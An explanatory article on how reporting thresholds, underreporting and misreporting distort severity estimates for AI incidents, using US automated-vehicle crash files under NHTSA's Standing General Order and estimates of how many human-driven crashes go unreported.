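# Estimating how severe AI incidents are from crash reports and news coverage

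## What a severity estimate measures and how missing cases distort it

Harm from AI systems in everyday use can range from a scratched bumper to a death. Estimating the severity of AI incidents means working out how much harm occurs at each level. For most systems nobody observes this directly, so analysts rely on records made for other purposes. Some are reports that regulators require companies to file, and others are news stories that projects such as the AI Incident Database collect and sort. Both kinds of record leave out incidents, usually mild ones more often than serious ones, so the recorded injuries are not representative of all injuries. Road traffic is a good place to study this problem because researchers have compared police files with hospital and insurance records for decades, and companies that run automated cars in the United States have to report their crashes.

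### Counts, shares and rates

People use "severity" for three different numbers. The count is the number of incidents in a given place and period that reached a certain level of harm, such as serious injury. The severity share is the fraction of incidents in a set that reached that level. The severity rate is the count divided by exposure, which is the amount of use that could have produced an incident, measured in, for example, miles, trips, users or conversations. The severity rate equals the overall incident rate multiplied by the severity share, so the share alone doesn't measure danger.

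Figures from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, include both a count and a rate. Its cars had covered about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies a count of three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Dividing by the mileage gives a rate of roughly 0.01 crashes per million miles, which matches the rate Waymo publishes, against about 0.2 for the human benchmark. The fraction of Waymo's crashes that were serious is a separate measure, which depends on how many minor collisions are counted as crashes.

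Three is also a very small number, and one more serious crash would raise the rate by a third. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that severe outcomes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a safety difference statistically. Their main complaint is that people compare systems using data collected for monitoring or compliance, which was not designed for that purpose. One form of the mistake is to read a count as if it were a rate. A company with more cars on the road, or a chatbot with more users, will probably produce more failures even if it is no less reliable. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, note that a raw count of AI incidents reflects the true frequency of harm per unit of use, the amount of use, and how readily people notice and report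 incidents. A rise in the count could come from any of the three.

Severity shares are useful because they can be calculated without mileage, which few operators publish. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used them to cover every company that reports automated-driving crashes to the federal regulator. After narrowing the automated and human sides to comparable crashes, Jang found that 28% of the driverless crashes involved an injury, against 66% of the human ones. This gap doesn't by itself show that driverless cars crash more gently, because they often travel with nobody inside to hurt. The injury share was 14% for crashes of empty cars and 44% for crashes of cars with passengers. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent gap to occupancy alone. These percentages also can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people do. A software update that prevented half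 of a fleet's parking scrapes, and nothing else, would raise the fleet's severity share even though no more people were hurt.

### Automated cars and the police injury scale

The evidence often involves two kinds of driving automation. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in Waymo's taxis, performs the whole driving task within set conditions, such as a particular city. It corresponds to Levels 3 to 5 on the scale set by the engineering body SAE. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human driver must keep watching the road. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains both terms in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires named companies to report certain crashes involving either kind. The distinction also affects crash records, because ADS vehicles tend to carry sensors that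 log a crash in detail, while most Level 2 cars belong to private owners and the manufacturer may hear of a crash late or never.

US police rate crash injuries on a five-letter scale called KABCO. K means killed, which under the national guideline includes anyone who dies within 30 days of the crash (Utah Highway Safety Office, *Injury Severity Levels from Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes*). A is a suspected serious injury. The Federal Highway Administration notice *The National Definition For Serious Injuries* lists the injuries that qualify, including a broken arm or leg, crush injuries, paralysis, extensive burns, and unconsciousness on leaving the scene. B is a lesser injury visible at the scene, C is a possible injury that someone reports or claims, and O is no apparent injury.

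### Three faults of a record

Some incidents are missing because no rule requires anyone to report them. A reporting threshold is the least harm or damage that must be reported, and thresholds vary a good deal. Ye, in a dissertation on crash severity models, contrasts Wisconsin, where in 2003 a crash without injuries became reportable at $1,000 of damage to private property, with Pennsylvania, where such a crash was reportable only if a vehicle could not leave under its own power. A crash that only dented a door could therefore be recorded in Wisconsin but not in Pennsylvania, even if everyone followed the reporting rules.

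A threshold therefore changes the denominator of the severity share. Jang assembled 2,450 ADS incidents from the federal files, and only 319 of them involved an evident injury or a deployed airbag. Dividing the same number of serious injuries by 319 instead of 2,450 makes the share nearly eight times as high. Both shares are correct, but comparing them is a mistake because they describe different sets of crashes.

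Underreporting is the absence of incidents that meet the reporting threshold. Ye uses the word only in this sense, which is useful because much writing on crash data confuses underreporting with the absence of crashes below the threshold. Drivers settle privately or worry about their insurance premiums, so they don't file a report that the law requires. Lowering the threshold would not help, because it would add to the crashes that people are supposed to report and don't.

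The remaining problem is that some recorded incidents are assigned the wrong severity. Yannis, Katsochis and Papadimitriou (2013), in *Misreporting Injury Severity in European Road Accidents*, call this misreporting to distinguish it from underreporting. Police judge injuries at the roadside, without X-rays. Wang (2023), in *KABCO-to-MAIS Translators*, compared police codes with a medical scale that ranks each person's worst injury. Wang's estimates for all US crashes show that about 37% of the people police coded A had a minor injury or none. Police also rated some injuries too low, as about 8% of the people coded C, "possible injury", had an injury that the medical scale ranks as moderate or worse.

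Even a low rate of coding errors can distort the count of serious cases, because mild cases far outnumber them. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 incidents cause no injury and 10 cause a serious one. Miscoding 1% of the 900 as serious would raise the serious count from 10 to 19. Early reporting can also make a code wrong. Companies must report to NHTSA soon after they get notice of a crash, sometimes before they know whether anyone was hurt. If someone was, the severity on file will be too low unless a later report corrects it.

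### The selection formula

How far missing incidents distort a severity share follows from a short piece of arithmetic. Let p(s) be the true share of incidents at severity s. Let r(s) be the reporting probability, the chance that an incident of severity s enters the record. Then:

share of the record at severity s = p(s) × r(s) ÷ [the sum of p(k) × r(k) over every severity k]

The recorded share of incidents at severity s is the portion of all incidents that have severity s *and* enter the record, divided by the portion that enter the record at any severity, which is the average reporting probability. If the reporting probability is the same at every severity, it cancels and the recorded share equals the true share. This holds even if the record contains only one incident in a hundred, apart from random variation in small samples. If the probability differs between severities, the recorded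 shares are biased, and a larger record with the same imbalance has the same bias. A reporting threshold is the case where the reporting probability is zero for all incidents below it.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Of 1,000 incidents, 900 cause damage only, 90 cause a minor injury and 10 a serious one. A regulator's file and the press each pick up some of them, with the reporting probabilities in brackets:

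| | All incidents | Regulator's file | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 900 | 180 (20%) | 4.5 (0.5%) |
| Minor injury | 90 | 54 (60%) | 1.8 (2%) |
| Serious injury | 10 | 9.5 (95%) | 5 (50%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 243.5 | 11.3 |
| Serious cases as a share of the total | 1.0% | 3.9% | 44% |

The regulator's file is good by most standards and includes nearly every serious case. But it is missing four-fifths of the crashes that only dented a bumper, so it overstates the serious share about fourfold. Serious injuries make up 44% of incidents in the news but only 1% of actual incidents. News coverage also misses half of the serious injuries. Someone who relied on news stories would think the typical incident was far worse than it is and would also undercount the people badly hurt.

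Missing minor incidents do not distort the rate of serious injury, because the recorded rate at a given severity is the true rate multiplied by the reporting probability at that severity. Suppose the 1,000 incidents happened over 100 million miles. The true rate of serious injury is then 0.1 incidents per million miles, the regulator's file gives 0.095, and the news gives 0.05. The regulator's file is wrong by a factor of four on the share but by only 5% on the rate. Where exposure is known, this is a strong reason to use rates for severe incidents and to treat shares with suspicion.

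In real crash data, milder injuries are also less likely to be reported. *Incomplete Accident Reporting* (Elvik and Mysen, 1999) pooled 49 studies from 13 countries and found that official road statistics included on average 95% of deaths, 70% of injuries that led to a hospital admission, 25% of those that hospitals treated without admission and 10% of those treated outside hospitals. The ratio of admitted to outpatient injuries in an official file would therefore be 2.8 times the true ratio. *Extent and Some Implications of Incomplete Accident Reporting*, an earlier review of 18 studies by Hauer and Hakkert, estimated that about 5% of deaths, 20% of hospital cases and perhaps 50% of all injuries were missing. Both reviews found that milder injuries are missing more often, though they disagree about how many.

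Hauer and Hakkert found that the chance of a report depends not only on severity but also on the victim's age, whether the victim was driving, and the number of vehicles involved. In Elvik and Mysen's pooled studies, car occupants had the highest reporting rate and cyclists the lowest, and the rate for hospital-treated injuries ranged from 21% in one country to 88% in another. An r(s) estimated in one setting may therefore be badly wrong in another.

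The probability that the press reports an incident may even change from month to month. Abraham and colleagues compared autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, with the collisions that companies testing such vehicles in California must report to the state. From 2019 to early 2025, the two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.199. The database had at most four such incidents in any month, and numbers that small would keep the correlation low even if the probability of reporting never changed. Still, the trend in crashes probably can't be inferred from news coverage.

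Missing cases also distort conclusions about what causes severe injuries. Yamamoto, Hashiji and Shankar (2008), in *Underreporting in traffic accident data*, fitted models of injury severity with and without an allowance for missing mild cases. The models without this allowance overestimated the effect of several factors, including fixed objects such as poles and barriers.

Epidemiologists know this problem from new diseases. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) describes how people with severe symptoms seek care and enter the surveillance database while people with mild symptoms stay at home, which makes the infection look deadlier than it is. Every correction the paper reviews needs data from outside the database, because the recorded cases reveal only the product of p(s) and r(s), and many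 different pairs have the same product. The invented regulator's file would contain the same 243.5 incidents if only 243.5 had happened and all of them had been filed.

The alternative is to assume a shape for the missing part of the distribution. Morando (2025), in *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes*, did this for US rear-end crashes without injuries, using a federal file that includes a crash only if at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Morando measured severity by the change in a vehicle's speed at impact and modeled the observed distribution as a population distribution multiplied by a reporting function. As severity increases, the population curve falls steadily and the reporting curve rises from near zero to near one. Fitting the two curves to the file gave an estimate that about 77% of cases were missing, including both crashes below the tow-away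 threshold and crashes that nobody reported. The model fits the recorded crashes well, but almost all of the mildest impacts are missing from the file, so the estimate for them depends on the assumed shape. Morando advises caution with the 77% until someone can check it against outside data.

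## What the US regulator's crash files contain and leave out

The Standing General Order is the only nationwide US rule that requires companies to report crashes involving driving automation. It applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it, of which there were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Car owners and independent dealers don't have to report anything. NHTSA has amended the order three times since 2021, so whether a given kind of crash appears in the files depends partly on when it happened.

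### Four versions since 2021

NHTSA served the first version of its Standing General Order on 108 carmakers, technology firms and ride-hailing companies on June 29, 2021. An August amendment required companies to file through an online portal but did not change the order's substance, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Companies had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it and file an update on the tenth day, according to Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). They had to include all other ADS crashes that caused an injury or any property damage in monthly reports, according to a supporting statement by NHTSA (2021). NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect on May 15, 2023.

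NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies now have five days to report the more serious crashes and until the 15th of the following month to report the rest. The amendment added a damage threshold for minor ADS crashes, and companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing. If several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, one report is now usually enough. Companies also no longer have to send updates on fixed dates, or monthly reports when they have had no crashes.

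Each of these changes lowers the number of reports even if the number of crashes stays the same. A drop in reports after June 2025 is therefore not evidence that automated cars became safer. The share of reported ADS crashes that are severe also rises, because the rules removed minor crashes and kept all the severe ones.

NHTSA changed how it sorts crashes at the same time. In its charts, it used to count a crash as an ADS crash if the company had said the car was equipped with an ADS, and it now goes by the system that was switched on. Companies had sometimes labeled Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2, and NHTSA is working with them to correct this. Crashes where the company did not report the system type are in a separate file called "Other", which is easy to overlook.

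### What a company has to report now

A crash qualifies only if it happened on a publicly accessible road and the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts, even if it failed. "Crash" means a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. This includes another vehicle's impact if the automated car's braking, steering or other behavior allegedly contributed to it, even if the automated car touched nothing.

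The table gives the triggers. The last three rows apply only when nothing in the rows above them happened.

| What happened in the crash | ADS engaged | Level 2 engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Someone went to a hospital by transport for medical treatment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle struck a vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
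| An airbag deployed | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Within 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object | Monthly | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less in any other crash | No report | No report |

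The five-day triggers apply to every person and vehicle in the crash. If a driverless taxi is undamaged but the other car's airbag deploys, the taxi's operator still has to report within five days. A vulnerable road user is anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so the term includes motorcyclists as well as pedestrians and cyclists.

Neither file can be used to count minor injuries, because a minor injury alone does not trigger a five-day report. An example is a passenger who bruises a shoulder and goes home. If an ADS was driving, the crash may still reach the monthly file because of damage to the cars. If a Level 2 system was engaged, the injury goes unrecorded unless something else, such as an airbag deployment, makes the crash reportable.

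### A threshold that depends on who struck whom

When an ADS crash does less than $1,000 of damage, whether it enters the file depends on factors other than the amount, such as which vehicle hit the other. The file includes a crash in which a driverless car backs into a parked van and does $600 of damage, but not one in which a van backs into a parked driverless car and does the same damage. NHTSA designed the rule to exclude the many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car, because reports of minor "fender benders" had seldom helped its investigations.

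The wording also excludes low-damage rear-end collisions in which the automated car was moving, perhaps braking harder than the driver behind expected. If an automated car brakes suddenly and the two cars behind it collide, with little damage and no injury, that crash is excluded too, because the automated car was not the only vehicle involved and did not strike anything.

As an invented example, suppose a fleet has 100 two-car bumps that each cost less than $1,000 and meet none of the five-day triggers. The automated car hit the other car in 25 of them and was hit in the other 75. Only those 25 enter the file, so anyone using it to estimate the share of these bumps in which the automated car hit the other car would get 100% instead of 25%. The reporting probability in the selection formula can therefore depend on the type of crash as well as its severity.

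A dollar threshold is also a poor measure of force. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the car industry's trade association, points out that a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 when the car has automated-driving sensors. The same impact could be below the threshold for one vehicle and above it for another.

### Companies report only what they learn

A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it. Notice includes information from any source and in any form, such as data from the car, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company has to report an alleged crash before it has verified the facts, and even if it disagrees with them. It doesn't have to report a crash it has received no information about.

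The crash count depends on telemetry, the data that a car sends to its manufacturer or operator. Without it, the maker of a Level 2 car relies on the owner, who may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. If two carmakers' cars each have 100 reportable crashes, and one company learns of 95 through telemetry while the other hears about 30 from customers, the first will appear to have about three times as many crashes. NHTSA warns more generally against treating the reports as statistically representative of all crashes.

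Manufacturers can take weeks to learn of even a fatal crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, into two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, a Level 2 system made by Ford. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that program to send crash data. It learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of a crash in Philadelphia a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Two cases are too few to estimate how many fatal Level 2 crashes are missing from the regulator's files, but they make it unsafe to assume that none are.

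The San Antonio case also shows that publicity can bring a crash into the official file. News stories count as notice, and NHTSA checks media and police reports to see whether companies are filing the required reports. A crash that makes the news is therefore probably more likely to be in the file than an equally serious crash that doesn't. An analyst who uses news coverage to check the file, or the file to check news coverage, can't treat the two as independent.

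### Why the Level 2 file looks severe

NHTSA expects to receive 3,704 crash reports a year for Level 2 driver assistance systems and 5,425 for automated driving systems (ADS), with 2,810 of the ADS reports filed within five days and 2,615 filed monthly. It produced these figures to estimate the paperwork. NHTSA says the Level 2 figure is consistent with what it has received under the current rules, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers it too low.

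A Level 2 crash enters the file only if someone died or went to a hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. These criteria make the Level 2 crashes on file look severe. About 48% of the expected ADS reports are monthly reports of property damage, which companies never file for Level 2 cars. Many of the five-day ADS reports may also cover crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed.

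Suppose, for illustration, that each file contained 50 serious-injury crashes a year. They would make up 1.3% of the Level 2 reports and 0.9% of the ADS reports, so Level 2 crashes would look more severe. If the analyst dropped the monthly ADS reports, the ADS share would rise to 1.8%, and ADS crashes would look more severe. Removing ADS crashes in which towing was the only trigger would raise the share further, even though the number of serious-injury crashes would still be 50.

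Even if the reporting triggers were identical, the two files would be hard to compare because companies learn of Level 2 crashes less reliably. The number of reports also doesn't reflect the number of vehicles. According to the Alliance, about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year were available with a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. The robotaxi fleet is tiny by comparison, yet NHTSA expects more reports about ADS vehicles.

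An analyst can't calculate crash rates from these files alone, because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. If an operator publishes its mileage, as Waymo does, the analyst can use that, but only if the miles and crashes cover the same vehicles, places and dates.

### From reports to crashes

Each row in the public files is a report, and one crash can have several reports. An updated report keeps its ID but gets a new version number, so analysts usually keep only the latest version. The Same Incident ID field links reports that different companies filed about the same crash, but it can be missing or wrong if, for example, a company entered an incorrect vehicle identification number. An automatic merge will therefore miss some duplicates, and finding them means comparing the month, place, vehicles and description by hand. This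 is harder because NHTSA removes the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number for privacy reasons.

The severity field contains the highest severity that anyone has alleged, which may be higher or lower than the actual severity. A company must update a five-day report if it gets materially new information about the injury, but it does not have to seek that information. NHTSA expects companies to update about 9% of their five-day reports on Level 2 crashes and 4% of those on ADS crashes. A low update rate may mean that the first reports were mostly right, or that the companies heard nothing more about the people involved.

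Companies are required to update only their five-day reports. If a company files a monthly report and later learns that the crash sent someone to a hospital, it must file a five-day report, because a hospital trip is a more serious trigger. But if a passenger later complains of a sore neck and never goes to a hospital, the company can leave the monthly report as it is.

Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The narrative is the most useful for judging severity. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found that even the published narratives could be vague. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA that "minor damage" sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and at other times something more like a broken rear windshield. When a company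 redacts the whole narrative, analysts don't have even that vague description. Excluding these crashes is a bad solution because it removes more crashes from the companies that redact most.

### Late and incomplete filings

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla sent many of them in a single batch and others one after another. It blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA wanted to find out the cause and extent of the delays and whether any reports of earlier crashes were still outstanding (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

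Because some reports arrive late, plotting crashes by the month they happened makes recent months look safer than they were. Plotting them by submission date makes a batch of old reports look like a sudden wave of accidents. It is better to use the month of the crash and mark the latest months as incomplete. NHTSA releases the files monthly, so comparing successive releases also shows how much the count for each past month is still growing.

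On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled toward the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise promptly reported the crash to NHTSA, but its first reports described the impact and left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million penalty in a consent order with NHTSA in September 2024. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine.

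The omission would have misled anyone who used the narrative to work out what the automated system did, though it would not have changed a count of crashes. A human driver caused the initial collision, but the car's own maneuver after stopping caused the dragging. Someone who had only the file could spot Tesla's delays from the dates, but nothing in Cruise's first reports would have revealed the omission.

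Companies that fail to report on time, fully or truthfully currently face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. These penalties give companies a strong reason to file, but companies can't report crashes they don't know about.

### Harm without a collision

The order covers crashes, and a crash requires an impact. If a driverless car stops so abruptly that a passenger is injured hitting the seat in front, but the car hits nothing and causes no other collision, the incident doesn't count as a crash. Delaying an ambulance doesn't count either.

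In July 2026, NHTSA reported a pattern of such interference in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. AI Directory reported that officials in Austin discussed a case in which a driverless car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes. Nobody knows how many patients such delays have harmed, and even a complete crash file would not include this information. To find out, someone would have to link the cars' movements to dispatch and medical records and estimate what would have happened if the ambulance had arrived sooner.

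NHTSA knows about these incidents from other sources, and the order does not prevent it from investigating them. However, it has refused to make companies report near misses, because of the extra work. A severity estimate based on the crash files therefore measures only harm from collisions, not all harm from automated cars.

### California's own reports

California has collected collision reports for longer than the federal government. Its testing rules date from 2014 and required companies with testing permits to report within ten days any collision that caused property damage, injury or death. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has published each report, including a description of the collision. The rules set no dollar threshold and applied regardless of who struck whom, so they covered the low-damage bumps to stationary test cars that the federal order now excludes.

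The state file therefore covered the least severe crashes more fully, but only in one state and only for companies testing there. The same crash could be in both the state and federal files, so adding the two would count it twice.

California planned further rules for July 2026 that would require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and let emergency officials tell them to keep driverless cars out of particular areas, according to AI Directory. These rules address blocked ambulances and emergency scenes, not the completeness of collision data. Anyone extending a series of Californian collision reports past that date should check which reporting rule and permit applied to each crash before treating a change in the count as a change in safety.

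### The 2026 dispute over what the files are for

NHTSA needed approval from the White House budget office to keep collecting the reports, and in March 2026 it asked for public comments. It received fourteen, four of them from one person. Most supported extending the order, but they differed on what it should cover.

IIHS wanted data that researchers could use to compare automated cars with human drivers. It asked for monthly mileage by location, a single up-to-date record for each crash, consistent ID numbers and an end to the redaction of whole narratives. It also asked NHTSA to mark which crashes came from five-day reports and which from monthly ones, and to code injuries on the KABCO scale, since the order's injury levels look similar but may not follow the same definitions. In its own study, IIHS had discarded most of the reported crashes because they were less serious than those people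 usually report to the police. It suggested aligning the order with police reporting, with a simpler procedure for minor crashes if NHTSA still wanted to use them to find defects.

Consumer Reports was more concerned about crashes that never get into the file. It argued that a manufacturer that can receive data from its cars should have to find and report crashes, even if it set up its data program for another purpose. The probability that a crash is reported would then depend less on each company's choices, although crashes of cars that cannot transmit data could still go unreported. Consumer Reports also wanted a strong presumption against keeping the details of crashes on public roads secret.

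The Alliance for Automotive Innovation proposed ending Level 2 reporting, dropping ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, and counting a system as involved only if it had been on within five seconds of the crash, instead of 30. It argued that the growing number of cars with Level 2 systems makes the burden much larger than the number of reports suggests, because manufacturers have to examine every crash they hear about to decide whether it qualifies. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year under a separate program, though not all involved cars with driver assistance.

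The Alliance also objected that the data are unsuitable for statistical comparison because they lack mileage. This is a fair criticism of many uses of the files but a weaker argument for collecting less data, since the mileage that IIHS requested would remove part of the problem. Shortening the window to five seconds would exclude crashes in which a driver had taken over from the system ten seconds before the crash and was still regaining control. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for the handover and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on.

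NHTSA left the order unchanged in its reply, published in May 2026. It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" for safety defects and said it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It said that requiring total mileage would change the program's purpose and add work, and that it can ask a company for mileage during an investigation. It also rejected extra verification because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh. It promised only to consider ways to make the layout of the public files easier to use.

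This is a reasonable position for an agency looking for defects. A single report of a car that failed to detect a cyclist can justify an investigation, however many miles were driven. But the missing mileage and uneven reporting are serious problems for estimating how often cyclists get hurt. NHTSA's answer means that researchers will have to keep correcting for them with data from outside sources.

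A permanent regulation might eventually resolve some of these problems. The US government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda listed a proposal that would largely turn the order into a regulation and might widen its reporting requirements, according to the law firm Sidley. In late May 2026, NHTSA was still planning the proposal and had not published it. The safety rules NHTSA's head discussed in July 2026 are a separate project about how driverless cars should behave on the road, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports. The current order expires three years after it was issued, so the duty to report ends in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends or replaces the order.

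## How many human-driven crashes go unreported

Human drivers have no equivalent of the Standing General Order. Their crashes enter US national statistics through police reports, which covered an estimated 6.1 million crashes in 2023 (NHTSA, *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes*, 2025). Researchers often use these reports to compare automated cars with human drivers, so they need to know what share of crashes the police never record. NHTSA has published two very different estimates, about 30% in the *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015) and 53% in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023). Most of the difference comes from crashes that drivers say the police knew about but that never became a police report.

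### Surveys, hospital records and insurance claims

In a household survey, researchers ask a random sample of people whether they have had a crash and whether the police know about it. This can reveal crashes that left no paperwork. In NHTSA's survey, 13% of crashes had been reported to neither the police nor an insurer. But people forget small bumps, misdate old crashes and may not admit to driving without a license. Even a large survey contains few serious injuries, and it can't include people who died.

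Hospital linkage works better for serious injuries. Researchers search police records for each patient hurt in traffic, matching details such as name, birth date and time of the crash. The share of patients without a match estimates the share the police missed. This estimate will be too high if misspelled names or wrong dates prevent true matches, and the method can't find crashes in which nobody needed a hospital.

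Comparing the totals in the two files is easier but can mislead badly. *What is counted counts* (Soltani, Schwarcz and colleagues, 2022) used 11,403 police injury records from San Francisco and 10,223 from the city's main trauma hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. Only 4,415 injuries were in both files, so the police file contained 43% of the hospital's cases, even though its larger total makes it look complete. The remaining police records were for people with no record at that hospital. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* compares US police data with hospital data and puts the shortfall at about 16% for pedestrian injuries and 37% for cyclist injuries. If those figures come from totals, they probably understate how many patients the police missed.

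Insurers hear about many minor crashes because drivers want someone to pay for repairs. *Underreporting and selection bias of serious road traffic injuries* (Branion-Calles, Godfreyson and colleagues, 2025) linked insurance claims, police reports and hospital admissions in British Columbia, where every vehicle owner must buy basic cover from the same insurer. The claims included 96% of the seriously injured drivers who appeared in any of the three sources, and around 80% of the cyclists and pedestrians. But claims miss damage that owners pay for themselves, and a claims adjuster often decides what counts as serious.

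Cameras can record crashes without relying on drivers' memory. The telephone survey describes an earlier NHTSA project in which researchers put cameras in the vehicles of 109 drivers around Washington, DC. They saw 82 crashes, of which only 15 had been reported. However, 49 of the 82 were low-force events such as hitting a curb. If all 15 reported crashes were among the other 33, 55% of those 33 went unreported. The sample is too small and too local to give a national rate.

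### What drivers told NHTSA

NHTSA estimated that 29.3% of crashes in the United States went unreported, with a 95% confidence interval of 26.7% to 31.9%. The share was 35.6% for crashes that only damaged a vehicle and 15.4% for those that injured the respondent. These estimates come from a survey of landline and cell phone users between December 2009 and May 2010. Interviewers screened 32,734 people aged 16 or over and collected data on 2,299 crashes from the previous 12 months. Respondents said that 697 of these were unreported, or 31% after excluding 47 crashes for which they didn't know or wouldn't say. Weighting the answers to represent the US population lowered this to 29.3%.

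Most people who hadn't reported a crash said that the damage or injuries weren't serious enough. The median repair cost was $762 for unreported crashes and about $2,000 for reported ones, which fits this explanation. Single-vehicle crashes made up 39% of the unreported damage-only crashes but 15% of the reported ones, perhaps because there was no other driver to dispute who was at fault. Only seven of the 697 gave lack of insurance as the reason, though NHTSA suspects that some respondents preferred to give a more acceptable answer.

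NHTSA's previous survey, from 1981, put the unreported share at 47%. The raw counts from that survey, 264 unreported crashes and 215 reported ones, would give 55%, and weighting may explain the difference. Cell phones have since made it easier to call the police, so some of the fall from 47% to 30% is probably real. But interviewers in the later survey asked about the previous twelve months, up from four in 1981. If people forget trivial crashes sooner than serious ones, the longer period would lower the unreported share even if drivers were no more likely to report a crash.

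The 1981 researchers also searched for the police reports, a step NHTSA didn't repeat in 2010. They couldn't find one for about half of the crashes that people said had been reported. Some reports may have been lost in the poor filing systems of the time. Still, this is a good reason to treat the 30% as the share of crashes that drivers *believed* had gone unreported, which could be well below the share missing from police files.

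### How Blincoe and colleagues reached 60% and 32%

The later estimates try to measure what is missing from the files themselves. These are the figures for 2019:

| Type of crash | In police files | Missing | Total | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 4.39 million | 6.50 million | 10.89 million | 59.7% |
| Injury | 2.22 million | 1.04 million | 3.27 million | 31.9% |
| Fatal | 33,621 | 0 | 33,621 | 0% |
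| All | 6.65 million | 7.55 million | 14.19 million | 53.2% |

The shares of crashes missing from police files come from an earlier edition, *The Economic and Societal Impact Of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2010 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2015). For damage-only crashes, the calculation starts with 16.9 million insurance claims for vehicles whose occupants weren't hurt. Respondents to the telephone survey had reported 78.8% of such cases to an insurer, so the total should be 16.9 ÷ 0.788, or about 21.5 million vehicles. Police files contained about 8.7 million, or 40% of that total. The 2023 edition applied the same percentage to newer police counts.

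The survey also implied that drivers had reported about 13.8 million of those vehicles to the police, but about 5.1 million of these were not in the police files. Blincoe and colleagues assume that the police knew of these crashes and wrote no report, often because the damage was below the state's reporting threshold. They asked police forces how often an officer's response to a crash led to a written report. The six that sent data had rates from under 1% to 95%, with an average of 54%. State police may have written some of the missing reports, so these data are weak support for the exact number, but they show that calling the police doesn't guarantee a record.

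The 60% therefore combines crashes that drivers should have reported with crashes below the reporting threshold, so it doesn't measure how often drivers break the rules. In 2019 the threshold ranged from $300 of damage in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. In the telephone survey, the median repair after an unreported damage-only crash cost $723, so many of these crashes would have been below the most common threshold, $1,000. The 2023 estimates are meant to exclude parking lots, but about 40% of the unreported damage-only crashes in the survey happened in parking lots or driveways, and insurers pay for those too. If such claims remain in the 16.9 million, police miss less than 60% of the damage-only crashes on roads.

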